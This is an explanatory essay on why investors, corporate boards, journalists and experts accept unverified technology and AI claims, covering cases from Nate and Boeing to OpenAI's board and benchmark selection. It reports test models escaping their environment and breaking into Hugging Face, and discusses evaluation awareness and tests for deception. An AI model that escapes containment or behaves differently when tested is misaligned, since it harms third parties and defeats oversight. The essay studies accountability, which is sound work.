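### AI companies whose claims investors accepted

In 2018, Albert Saniger founded Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete a purchase on any shopping site with a single tap. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a 2025 press release from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that Saniger raised more than $40 million, that his pitch materials described Nate as "able to transact online without human intervention", and that he repeatedly told investors during due diligence that people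 handled only unusual cases. It also alleges that the true automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the orders by hand.

Investors could try the app, but a successful purchase was almost no evidence of automation, because the goods would arrive whether a person or a program filled in the form. Saniger also allegedly had staff prioritize investors' orders, according to CBS News' *Former nate CEO who used human workers instead of AI*. Timing the purchases might have been more revealing, because Nate promised to complete them in under three seconds, and a person could hardly type in an address that fast. An investor could have placed a few hundred orders at once, from accounts Nate did not know were hers, and timed them.

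Nate also had a dashboard showing its automation rate. Saniger allegedly restricted access to it, calling the data a trade secret. That was a weak excuse, since a percentage would not have told a competitor how the software worked.

Reporters found the problem before prosecutors brought charges. Engadget's *Tech founder charged with fraud for 'AI'* recounts that in 2022 The Information published sources' estimates that people had handled between 60% and 100% of Nate's transactions during 2021. The 60% estimate seems inconsistent with the prosecutors' automation rate of zero, though the sources and prosecutors may have counted differently. By then Nate had closed a $38 million round, led by the venture firm Renegade Partners in 2021, according to News Ghana's *Former Nate CEO Charged With Fraud Over False AI Claims*. Nate ran out of money and sold its assets in 2023, and its investors lost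 nearly all of their investment.

Saniger pleaded not guilty in December 2025, MLex reported. *The First Real Test* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, calls his case the first over claims about AI to head for trial instead of a settlement. As of June 2026, pretrial motions were due in September and a status conference was set for 5 November. The SEC's parallel civil suit was moving more slowly because the agency had to serve him in Spain.

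Kubient, an advertising company, sold shares to the public while promoting KAI, a product meant to use AI to detect fake views of online advertisements. It claimed in the offering documents that KAI had processed hundreds of millions of rows of data in real time and had prevented about 300% more fraud than competing products. The SEC alleged that Kubient had analysed no actual data to support this. The former chief executive pleaded guilty in a parallel criminal case over an accounting fraud, and a judge sentenced him in March 2025 to a year and a day in prison.

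In March 2024 two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions, paid the SEC a combined $400,000 to settle allegations that they had advertised AI capabilities they didn't have. Neither admitted wrongdoing. All these cases involve companies that were caught, so they can't show how common false AI claims are among companies that investors back.

### Short sellers and the law

Investors as a group do better than the record of venture funds suggests, because some of them profit from finding false claims. Short sellers borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back for less. Unlike a fund that wants to join a deal, they gain by proving that a company's technology doesn't work and don't need the company's goodwill.

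Nikola, a maker of electric and hydrogen trucks, released a video of a prototype that appeared to drive along a road. In September 2020 Hindenburg Research, which had bet against Nikola's shares, reported that the truck had been rolling downhill. Nikola later paid $125 million to settle with the SEC without admitting or denying its findings. Its founder, Trevor Milton, faced criminal charges and received a presidential pardon in March 2025.

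Short sellers could bet against Nikola because its shares traded publicly. Theranos and Nate were private, so outsiders had almost no way to borrow and sell their shares. A sceptic could decline to invest but could not easily profit from being right, so she had little reason to spend months collecting evidence.

A public offering also changes who is liable for a false statement. Under Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue over a material falsehood or omission in the filing that contains the prospectus, without proving the company meant to deceive them. Directors and the banks that sell the shares may also be liable unless they show they investigated reasonably. Investors in a private round generally have to prove that the company deceived them knowingly or recklessly.

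The threat gives bankers and directors a personal reason to check, and it works best on claims that an accountant or lawyer can verify. It doesn't stop every false claim, as Kubient's documents show.

### What Anthropic's prospectus tested

Anthropic filed publicly for a stock market listing in October 2026, giving outsiders figures that a private company can keep to itself. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports a net loss of $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026. About $72 billion of the loss came from revaluing convertible notes and similar instruments as the company's value rose, so the total is a poor measure of how the business is doing. Anthropic also disclosed agreements to spend at least $110 billion on computing with Amazon and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX's AI business.

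A US prospectus must include audited annual accounts, which the binder given to Theranos investors lacked. An auditor can confirm a contract or a payment from records and by asking the other party. No comparable outside check is required for claims about a model's safety. The SEC reviews whether a company has disclosed what the law requires, and every US prospectus carries a notice that the agency has not judged the document's accuracy.

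The filing was frank about this gap in places. Of its 335 pages, 93 covered risks, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic warned that models used to build their successors could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, and that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate them. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic also said that it makes judgement calls about whether a model is safe enough to release and cannot guarantee that its safeguards will be adequate.

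In an earlier draft, which Reuters reviewed, Anthropic also discussed evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Anthropic wrote that this "creates a significant limitation on our ability to assess model safety", according to Hindustan Times' *Selling shares, warning humanity of existential risk*. The company called safety work resource-intensive but did not say in the draft how much it spent.

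A company is legally liable for what it says in a prospectus, so The State of AI, a news site, argues that such warnings carry more weight there than in a blog post. That is partly right, but companies face much more liability for leaving out a danger than for exaggerating one, so their lawyers have good reason to list everything. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that long lists of risks are common. Readers can therefore infer little from the number of pages. Specific admissions, such as the one about evaluation awareness, are more useful because readers can use them to decide which of the company's own test results to discount.

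Readers disagreed about how candid Anthropic's S-1 was. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thought it played down the danger to make Anthropic sound like a normal company. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, objected that it said little about the risks to everyone else. The law encourages this focus on investors, since a prospectus exists to inform people buying shares. Even a warning that models may develop faster than safety measures, quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*, ends with the effect on Anthropic's business.

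Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic wrote in November 2026 that "a safety claim is only as sound as the eval behind it". Investors can't run those evaluations on unreleased models, and they would struggle to make Anthropic let someone else do so. The prospectus gives the founders a single special share with 50.1% of the votes on ordinary matters. A shareholder who doubts a safety claim can sell, but the founders and the board hold the power to demand a test.

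## Why do boards find out too late?

Directors can demand tests that shareholders can't. They appoint the chief executive, and they can ask for any internal record or stop a product launch. But most directors serve part-time alongside other careers, and they learn about the company's technology mainly from papers and briefings that managers prepare.

Directors usually receive board papers a few days before a meeting. By then, managers have decided which results to include, how to summarize them and who will present them. Directors can ask questions, but the person answering usually works for the chief executive, and they can't easily ask about a test they have never heard of.

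Bad news can also get lost without anyone hiding it. Suppose an engineer is worried about a serious fault, there are four managers between her and the board, and each has a 70% chance of passing the worry on. The worry reaches the board about 24% of the time (0.7⁴). If a director thought there was a 10% chance of such a fault and hears nothing, she should lower her estimate only to about 8%.

### Expertise, committees, channels and loyalty

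A board with no expert on the product, like Theranos's, may not know what to ask. Writing for the business school IMD in 2018, Anand Narasimhan and Nancy Lane point out that groups talk about what they already know, and speculate that Theranos's directors avoided discussing how the device worked.

Even a knowledgeable board can neglect safety if no committee is responsible for it. US stock exchanges require listed companies to have an audit committee, so some directors regularly spend time on the accounts. The exchanges don't require a similar committee for product safety. Without one, the full board has to fit safety in with everything else on its agenda.

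Engineers who know about a fault can rarely tell a director without going through their managers. A director who does hear from an engineer may hesitate to act if the chief executive recruited her, because she may owe him her seat and probably trusts him.

### The duty of oversight

Delaware law governs many large US companies, including Boeing and OpenAI. Since *Caremark* (1996), its courts have held that directors must try to stay informed about their company's risks. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the state's supreme court held that directors are liable for breaching this duty if they utterly fail to set up any system for reporting and control, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it.

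Either way, shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning the directors knew they were not doing their job. A board that made an honest effort and still missed the problem isn't liable. The judge in *Caremark* thought this might be the hardest claim in corporate law to win.

The courts later expected boards to oversee a company's central risks more closely. In 2019, Delaware's supreme court let a suit proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a deadly listeria outbreak. Inspectors had repeatedly found problems at Blue Bell's plants, but its board had no committee or regular process for food safety. In *Boeing*, Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place the Boeing ruling in a series of cases in which a product safety disaster exposed independent directors to personal liability.

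### Boeing and the 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX operated by Lion Air crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. Another, operated by Ethiopian Airlines, crashed in March 2019, killing 157. In both crashes, software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a faulty reading from a single sensor.

Shareholders sued Boeing's directors, and in September 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn allowed the main claim to proceed. She found that before the first crash no board committee had responsibility for aircraft safety and the board did not discuss it regularly. No rule required managers to report to the board on safety, so they did so only when they chose to, and their reports concentrated on production and sales. Employees had complained to management about the 737 MAX, but managers did not pass the complaints on to the board.

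The board first held a call about the Lion Air crash on 23 November, almost four weeks after it happened, and attendance was optional. According to the ruling, directors treated the crash largely as a public relations problem and accepted management's assurances that the aircraft was safe. In February 2019, the month before the second crash, they decided to put off their own investigation until regulators had finished theirs.

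David Calhoun, then the lead director, told reporters in 2019 that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the aircraft. Zurn inferred that his account was false and treated it as evidence that the directors knew what they should have done, which helped the shareholders show bad faith.

The directors also had a regulator's certificate to rely on. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft designs, but it delegates much of the checking to the manufacturer's own employees. A Boeing director who relied on the certificate was therefore relying partly on Boeing's staff. The FAA also depended on Boeing for information. In a 2021 agreement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the agency about MCAS, and as a result the manuals and training materials for airline pilots did not mention the software. Prosecutors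 charged only one of the two, and a jury later acquitted him.

Zurn was ruling on whether the case could continue, so she had to take the shareholders' allegations as true. But the shareholders had based them on many internal documents that Boeing had handed over, and she could infer that a safety discussion missing from the minutes had not happened. The parties settled before trial for $237.5 million, which insurers paid. Boeing also agreed to add a director with safety experience and to appoint an ombudsperson for employees who do delegated work for the FAA.

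### What OpenAI's directors said they were not told

In November 2023, a nonprofit board controlled OpenAI and owed its duty to the nonprofit's mission rather than to investors. On 17 November, four of the six directors removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. He returned five days later, after most of the staff threatened to leave.

Most of the detailed evidence about what the directors knew came later, in a lawsuit by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor. Helen Toner, one of the four, testified in May 2026 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from social media (*OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*, Daily Journal, 2026). According to live coverage by Robertson and Lopatto (2026), she had seen screenshots on Twitter and was not surprised, because she was used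 to the board being poorly informed.

Tasha McCauley, another of the four, described resistance to oversight and said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", the local news site Piedmont Exedra reported. One of the warning signs for the board was the deployment of GPT-4 in India, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Microsoft had tested the model there before its joint safety board with OpenAI approved it. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that OpenAI's independent directors found out only when an employee stopped one of them in a hallway after a six-hour board meeting in which nobody had mentioned the test.

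Senior employees knew more than the directors. RTÉ reported that Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and a director, spent about a year gathering evidence for the other directors that Altman had shown a "consistent pattern of lying". In October 2025 Sutskever testified that he had sent the independent directors a 52-page memo. He had kept it from Altman because he feared that Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear, and he had waited until most of the board was not obviously friendly with Altman. The *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* also shows that some of this evidence was weak. Much of it came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Sutskever had not checked some of the incidents with the people involved. Murati testified that Altman told different people opposite things, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman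 sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

Altman defended his honesty on the stand, Fortune (2026) reported. The former directors had also complained that he had not told them he controlled OpenAI's startup fund. He testified that he held the position temporarily because he was the only executive without OpenAI equity, and giving it to anyone else would have caused tax problems. He said he had never received money from the fund, according to Lopatto (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* notes that OpenAI argued Musk's lawsuit was mainly an attempt to damage a competitor. In 2024, two later OpenAI directors, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, had answered Toner's complaint about ChatGPT. They wrote that ChatGPT was a research project built on a model that had been available for more than eight months.

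That is a fair point about ChatGPT, since few people at OpenAI expected it to become so popular. It's a weaker answer to the India complaint, which was about a skipped safety approval. Musk's expert on nonprofit governance, David Schizer, made a similar argument about a later model, GPT-4 Turbo. He said no board should accept a chief executive releasing a model without a required safety review, even if the model turned out to be safe. Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, and he assumed their version of the facts was true.

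After Altman's return, the new board had the law firm WilmerHale review the dismissal. OpenAI published a summary of the review in March 2024. The firm examined more than 30,000 documents and concluded that a breakdown in trust between the board and Altman led to the dismissal, not concerns about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It found that Altman's conduct "did not mandate removal", and that the directors had acted quickly, without conducting a full inquiry or giving Altman a chance to respond.

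These conclusions are mostly compatible with the testimony. Toner said that a pattern of behaviour, rather than any one action, led to the dismissal, and directors can lose confidence in what they hear about safety without believing that a particular product is dangerous. The summary does not settle whether Altman misled the directors. They had learned of the problem through private conversations and a secret memo, so they could show employees little without exposing their sources. That probably made the dismissal harder to defend when the staff revolted.

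### What a safety committee can do

Boeing's experience is a reason for caution about safety committees. Its board set up a permanent one in August 2019. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight because workers had left out four bolts. A month later, an expert panel working for the FAA reported a disconnect between Boeing's senior managers and the rest of the company over safety culture. The committee may have prevented other accidents without anyone being able to tell, but it did not ensure that the board knew what was happening in the factory.

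OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has more power than most such committees. The four-member committee, chaired by machine learning professor Zico Kolter, can halt a release over anything from weapons of mass destruction to harm to users' mental health, according to Fortune (2025). When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it accepted conditions set out in the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025). The committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safety measures or stop a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety questions, its members may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

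The committee has used these powers. Kolter testified that it had formally asked for delays twice, that its requests for more data had caused others, and that nobody had pushed back. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, quotes this testimony and calls it encouraging, but notes that outsiders don't know which models the committee delayed or why.

The safety committee's information still comes largely from management. OpenAI said in 2024 that company leaders would brief the committee on safety evaluations for major releases. Under the memorandum, Kolter may attend meetings of the commercial company's board and receives whatever safety information that board receives, so if managers don't send the board a report, he need not receive it either. The nonprofit can require the company to provide staff and access to research, but Not For Private Gain found no public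 evidence of any employees dedicated to oversight. As of September 2026, all the nonprofit's directors except Kolter also sat on the company's board.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. On 27 June, staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to stop. The tests stopped on 4 July, when the models crashed an internal server, but resumed three days later. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were behind the attack on Hugging Face. Until then, management could not have told the committee about the models' role, but somebody could have reported the earlier signs. It is not public whether anybody did. A power to halt releases would have helped little, because the harm came from testing before release. But the committee's remit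 covers model development, so it could have demanded safer tests if it had known.

The committee should soon have a new source of information. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that the nonprofit research lab will review some of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception, and that the committee will receive the lab's full, unredacted findings. Transluce can also complain directly to the committee about access. Boeing's board had no comparable channel before the crashes.

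If Transluce finds that a test misses deceptive behaviour, the committee can make OpenAI fix the test, or delay a model's release until OpenAI has done so. It can also ask why the company refused a request for access. The committee's judgement matters more for unreleased models, because Transluce may not publish results about them. But the findings will cover only the models and tests OpenAI agreed to show, and part-time directors without technical staff may struggle to tell whether management's reply is adequate.

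A written warning also makes it harder for directors to claim ignorance. Under *Stone v. Ritter*, ignoring such a warning could count as a conscious failure to monitor. Shareholders enforced that duty at Boeing, but OpenAI's committee belongs to a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware would probably have to enforce it instead, and neither the memorandum nor Transluce's announcement requires the committee to send them the findings.

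## Why do journalists pass on claims they cannot test?

Unlike a director, a reporter can't demand a company's records, but she can publish what she finds without the company's permission. She can also talk to people directors seldom meet, such as junior staff, former employees and disappointed customers.

### What a reporter can check

A reporter can do much of her checking without technical knowledge. Lawsuits, regulators' warning letters and many company filings are public. She can phone a company's supposed partner to ask whether the partnership exists, compare announced revenue with filed accounts, or look up what the chief executive promised two years ago. Checks like these would have caught several of Theranos's false claims.

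Reporters have little access to the technology itself. They can seldom take a medical device away, and they would need a laboratory to test it. AI is a little easier to test because anyone can try a released chatbot, but a few hundred prompts are too few to reveal rare failures. Reporters can't try a model the company hasn't released, and they rarely see training data or the full results of the company's own safety tests.

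When a company says its new model passed safety tests, a journalist can usually report only that the company said so. The report is accurate, but some readers will assume that the newspaper checked the claim.

### The profile of Medvi

Reporters also pass on claims they could have tested. In April 2026 the New York Times profiled Medvi, which sells weight-loss drugs online through outside doctors and pharmacies. The article presented it as a business that one man had built with AI and almost no staff, on course for $1.8 billion in sales that year.

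The technology news site Futurism had investigated Medvi eleven months earlier. Its reporter Maggie Harrison Dupré recounts in *Why Is the New York Times Laundering the Reputation* that Medvi's "before and after" patients were strangers whose photos had been online for years, and that most of the faces had been altered. A doctor whom Medvi listed as a partner told Futurism he had nothing to do with the company. In February 2026, the FDA had sent Medvi a warning letter about misleading marketing. The Times mentioned the photos only after thirty paragraphs of praise and left out the letter.

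The following week the Times added an editor's note about the legal and regulatory actions against Medvi. "Our piece should have included that information," the newspaper wrote, as quoted by Dupré in *New York Times Makes Substantial Changes to Article*. The Times added the FDA letter and a pending class action over spam to the article, but did not call the business a fraud in the note. Medvi's founder blamed affiliate marketers for the fake doctors in the company's advertisements and said the FDA letter was directed at an affiliate, although it was addressed to Medvi.

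A web search would have turned up the letter. Jonathan Slotkin, a neurosurgeon and investor, told Futurism that the profile looked like a technology story but probably needed the questions reporters ask in health stories. That seems right, since a reporter who covers drug sellers would routinely look for FDA warnings.

The claim that AI explained Medvi's growth was harder to check. Techdirt's *The New York Times Got Played By A Telehealth Scam* argues that the growth had little to do with AI and a lot to do with fake doctors and altered photos. A reporter who confirmed all of Medvi's sales would still need the company's records of where its customers came from to know which explanation was right.

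### Access, embargoes and legal threats

A technology reporter writes about the same few companies every month and needs them to answer her calls. *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2009) points out that reporters have a reason to be nice to companies, and that a reporter known for exposing scandals may lose access. A company can give friendly outlets an early look at a new model or an hour with its chief executive. Other outlets can see who was invited, so the company doesn't have to threaten them.

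Some companies pressure journalists directly. When Fortune was preparing a sceptical article about the energy company Enron in 2001, Enron's chief executive called the reporter unethical. Three executives flew to New York to change her editors' minds, and the chairman phoned the managing editor to complain about one of her sources. Fortune published anyway, and Enron went bankrupt later that year. A magazine with fewer readers and advertisers might have found it harder to resist that pressure.

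Companies also send reporters news early on condition that they don't publish it before a set time. Such an embargo can help reporters by giving them time to read a long document and call experts, but it prevents checking if the time is very short or the terms forbid outside comment. In 2012, French researchers who claimed that genetically modified maize caused tumours in rats made reporters promise not to consult other scientists before publication. Many of the first articles therefore contained no independent criticism. The journal retracted the study the next year. An AI developer that publishes a hundred-page safety report on the day it releases a model creates a similar problem without an embargo, because outside experts can't read the report before the first articles appear.

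Reporters are also generally short of time. Everything-PR's *6 PR People for Every Journalist* (2026) cites US labour statistics showing 315,900 public relations specialists and about 49,300 reporters and broadcast news analysts.

Legal threats work partly because a newspaper can win a libel case and still spend years and a lot of money on it. A small outlet therefore has good reason to drop a story it believes is true. Companies can also threaten a newspaper's sources, as Theranos did.

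### Whom AI coverage quotes

Reporters who can't test a technology themselves usually ask an expert, and in AI many of the experts work for the companies. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Hanna Barakat, 2024) found that 67% of the people quoted in the New York Times's AI coverage from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. The experts who explained what a product could do were typically industry insiders, while the newspaper tended to present academics and campaigners as sceptics. Barakat doesn't report how many stories she analysed, so it is hard to tell how precise the 67% is.

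A larger study, *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026), links the choice of sources to the tone of the article. It analysed 208 articles about AI that the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. Three coders recorded whether each article gave more weight to AI's benefits or its costs, and whether the people it cited had a stake in the product discussed.

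| People cited | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people with a stake in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Only others, or nobody | 41 | 12% | 71% |

People with a stake appeared in 167 of the 208 articles, or 80%. Some were university researchers describing systems they were building, so a professor's title doesn't guarantee independence. Articles that cited former employees were more critical, and 56% of them focused mostly on drawbacks.

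The sources probably account for only part of the gap in tone. A reporter covering a product launch will quote the maker, and one covering police surveillance will quote other people, so the two articles would differ even if the sources had no influence on the reporters. Reporters can also add their own criticism, which is why 38% of the New York Times articles that cited only people with a stake still emphasised costs, compared with 7% at the Wall Street Journal.

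Newer research on the tone of AI coverage has produced mixed results. In *Covering AI in Danish business*, Vestergaard, Lind and Scharnberg (2026) coded the headlines and subheadings of 498 Danish articles from 2025 about AI in companies. They rated 47% as positive, 32% as neutral and 21% as negative, and found trade publications more positive than other media. They recommend that reporters investigate how AI promises turn out in practice. North American coverage leans towards caution, but *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) finds that much of this reflects the generally negative tone of news there.

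Articles can be critical of a technology without anybody having tested it. Vicsek and colleagues found more disappointment with AI than hype in their sample, and some articles predicted small, gradual improvements. ChatGPT came out five months after the sample ended. Reporters who doubted that AI would soon change much had no better access to unreleased models than enthusiastic reporters did.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

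Reporters sometimes expose what investors, directors and regulators have missed. The best evidence on how often comes from a 2010 paper by Dyck and colleagues in the *Journal of Finance*. They studied 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004, drawn from shareholder lawsuits. To remove frivolous cases, they left out suits that judges dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. They then read about 800 news items per case to find out who first exposed the alleged fraud. In 152 cases, someone other than the company's management or board did.

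| First to reveal the alleged fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers | 14.5% |
| News media | 13% |
| Industry regulators | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |

Stock analysts, shareholders, lawyers and others revealed the rest. The media did much better on big cases. When the economists weighted each case by the fines and settlements that followed, the media's share rose to 24% and the auditors' fell to 7%. A big scandal is a better story, and breaking one may help a reporter's career. Of the 17 reporters the economists could follow, three (18%) were promoted within a year, compared with 10% of colleagues in similar jobs, but that is a small sample.

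The Wall Street Journal and the New York Times revealed ten of the eleven frauds that daily news outlets brought to light. Such papers can afford lawyers and the loss of an advertiser, and insiders may also take their secrets to them.

The study probably understates how much reporters rely on insiders. It credited the media with a discovery only when an article cited no source for its information, named or anonymous, so a secret tip from an employee could still be counted as the newspaper's own.

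Insiders were important in the best-known technology cases. Former employees helped expose Theranos, and unnamed sources helped expose Nate. The Financial Times had internal documents from a company lawyer when it investigated Wirecard, a German payments firm that collapsed in 2020.

Fortune could question Enron largely from its published accounts, and Futurism could trace Medvi's photos on the web. But when a company's device or model doesn't work as claimed, there may be no public evidence of it, and a reporter then needs a source who has been inside the company.

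A reporter also does much better if her source has documents. A company can call a former employee bitter or badly informed, but it has a harder time explaining away its own test results or emails. Even without technical training, she can confirm who wrote an email and when, and her editors can show it to a judge if the company sues.

### How much stays hidden

A study of exposed frauds misses those that nobody has exposed. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many there are using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. After the Enron scandal, Andersen's other clients had to find new auditors, and reporters and short sellers searched those clients for the next scandal. The paper counts misconduct that began before this scrutiny and came to light afterwards, and compares former Andersen clients with other companies.

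Suppose the same share F of companies in each group was committing fraud. Ordinary scrutiny exposes a fraction d of these frauds, and the heavier scrutiny exposes a fraction s. Fraud is then exposed at F × d of the ordinary companies and F × s of Andersen's former clients. Dividing the first by the second gives d/s. Since s can't be more than 1, d can't be more than d/s, so the ratio is an upper limit on the share of frauds that ordinary scrutiny catches.

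The economists' best estimate of this limit is about one third, with a 95% interval from 24% to 45%. They also estimate that about 10% of large US public companies commit securities fraud in an average year. Both figures depend on what counts as fraud. Under a broader measure of securities fraud, the estimated share caught was 47%. The method also assumes that Andersen's clients were no more dishonest than other companies. If they were, the method would underestimate the true detection rate. The economists cite earlier research that found Andersen's audits about as rigorous as its competitors'.

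A company's clean record in the press is therefore weak evidence. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a company is committing fraud, and a third of frauds come to light, then hearing of no scandal should lower her estimate only to about 7%. Little of that drop comes from the press. If outsiders and employees reveal 152 of every 216 exposed frauds, and the media reveal 13% of those 152, then reporters are the first to expose about 3% of all frauds.

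### When insiders can't talk

Employees who speak up often suffer for it. In the 2009 paper, 82% of the named employees who revealed a fraud said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. A financial reward can outweigh that risk. Under US law, people who report fraud against the government can collect 15% to 30% of the money it recovers. In healthcare, where the government pays many of the bills, employees revealed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. Most false claims about the safety of an AI model wouldn't qualify for this reward, because they aren't used to get money from the government.

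Confidentiality agreements discourage employees from talking to reporters. Suppose ten employees know that a safety claim is false and each has a 10% chance of telling a reporter. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one does is about 65%. If an agreement with heavy penalties cuts each person's chance to 2%, the chance that at least one talks falls to 18%. Many editors want a second source before they print a serious accusation, and the chance that at least two employees talk falls from 26% to under 2%. One employee with a document might be enough, but taking documents usually breaks the agreement as well.

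In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, or risk losing equity they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. One employee who had refused to sign confirmed to Vox that he had expected to lose his equity. OpenAI said it had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and it released former employees from the promise. Until then, a reporter who heard no complaints from former staff couldn't tell whether they were content or had signed the agreement.

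Whistleblower laws don't always protect a reporter's sources. Boeing fired two internal auditors after they told a Seattle newspaper about weaknesses in the company's financial controls. In *Tides v. Boeing* (2011), a federal appeals court ruled that the law they relied on protected reports to regulators, Congress and supervisors, but not to the press. Someone with similar worries about an AI model may be safer going to a regulator, who might investigate for years before the public hears anything.

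## How can a demonstration or a benchmark score mislead an expert?

An expert who uses a product herself can still form a false belief about it, even if nobody has lied to her, because she may conclude more from a real result than it supports. With AI models the result is usually a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks for comparing models. The score depends on the tasks, the software around the model and the marking rules, but a capability claim often mentions only the model.

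### Staged and selected demonstrations

Theranos's dummy runs and Nikola's rolling truck were staged, so the audience never saw the product do what it appeared to do. In a selected demonstration, the product really does work at least once. Suppose a robot folds a shirt successfully in one attempt out of ten. A company that films twenty attempts has about an 88% chance of capturing at least one success (1 − 0.9²⁰), and the video would look much the same if the robot almost never failed. A viewer who doesn't know how many attempts the company filmed learns very little from it.

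The choice of task matters as much as the choice of attempt. In November 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis had nine language models control a simulated humanoid robot. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, completed 61 of 100 attempts across ten tasks, according to Laurente-Ticong in *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark*. It did very well on the toy piano, but none of the nine models got any laundry into the washing machine. A film of the piano playing would be accurate but would mislead anyone who wanted a robot to do laundry.

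Companies can select scores in the same way. Users of the website LMArena compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. In April 2025 Meta announced that its Llama 4 Maverick model had reached second place on the site. Meta had submitted an experimental version tuned for conversation, and the version it released ranked far lower once LMArena added it. Researchers from several universities and Cohere, a rival developer, then counted 27 versions that Meta had tested privately on the site before the launch.

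Testing many versions inflates the best score even if they are all equally good. If chance gives each rating a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest of 27 equally good versions will score about 20 points too high on average. LMArena tightened its rules and said Meta should have disclosed more clearly that it had customised the model.

Developers choose their own comparisons. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 by 5.5 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at about 5% of the cost per task. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) points out that OpenAI ran Fable, but not Astra, at its maximum effort setting. Astra's score covered all 122 tasks, while Fable's covered 113 because the leaderboard excluded nine on which a fallback model was used. thezvi, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart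 But Its Head Gets Dumb*, called OpenAI's launch charts "somewhat selected" and saw no reason to run Fable at its maximum except to make it look expensive.

Which model scores higher can also depend on the subject tested. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives GPT-6 Astra, the previous version, 166 points on a combined index and Claude Fable 5.1 164. On software engineering alone, Fable led 167 to 164.

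### Test material seen in training

Developers train models on enormous amounts of text, much of it from the web. If a benchmark's questions and answers are in that text, the model can score well by remembering them. Suppose a model could solve 40% of a test without having seen the answers, but has memorised the answers to 30% of the questions. It will score 58% (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.4). An outside expert who reruns the test will also get 58% and won't see the problem, though comparing that score with one on similar unpublished questions might reveal it.

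Keeping benchmark questions secret only helps if the developer can't see them. Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, built the FrontierMath benchmark from difficult, unpublished mathematics problems. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, compared with less than 2% for earlier models. Epoch didn't disclose until then that OpenAI had funded the benchmark. OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and solutions, under a verbal agreement not to train on them. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems said they hadn't known OpenAI was involved.

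The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. This version differed from the one OpenAI had announced and used less computing power, so the score doesn't show that OpenAI trained on the answers. After the dispute, Epoch publicly explained what OpenAI could see and arranged to withhold the solutions to 50 problems from the company. Epoch has since added a collection of unsolved problems, which had no answers to leak.

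Testers have become more suspicious of benchmarks. Epoch now reviews other groups' tests, and Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported four new verdicts in *The Epoch Brief* in October. Epoch verified one benchmark, called three flawed, and had too little information to judge four others. Artificial Analysis raised the share of hidden tests in its main index from 20% to 45% over a few updates, according to TRT Haber's *Yapay zekada liderlik yarışı*. During those updates, Claude Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra shrank from five points to nothing within about a week, although neither model had changed. Memorised answers may not be the reason, because the firm also replaced some of the tests.

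### A test setup that suits the model

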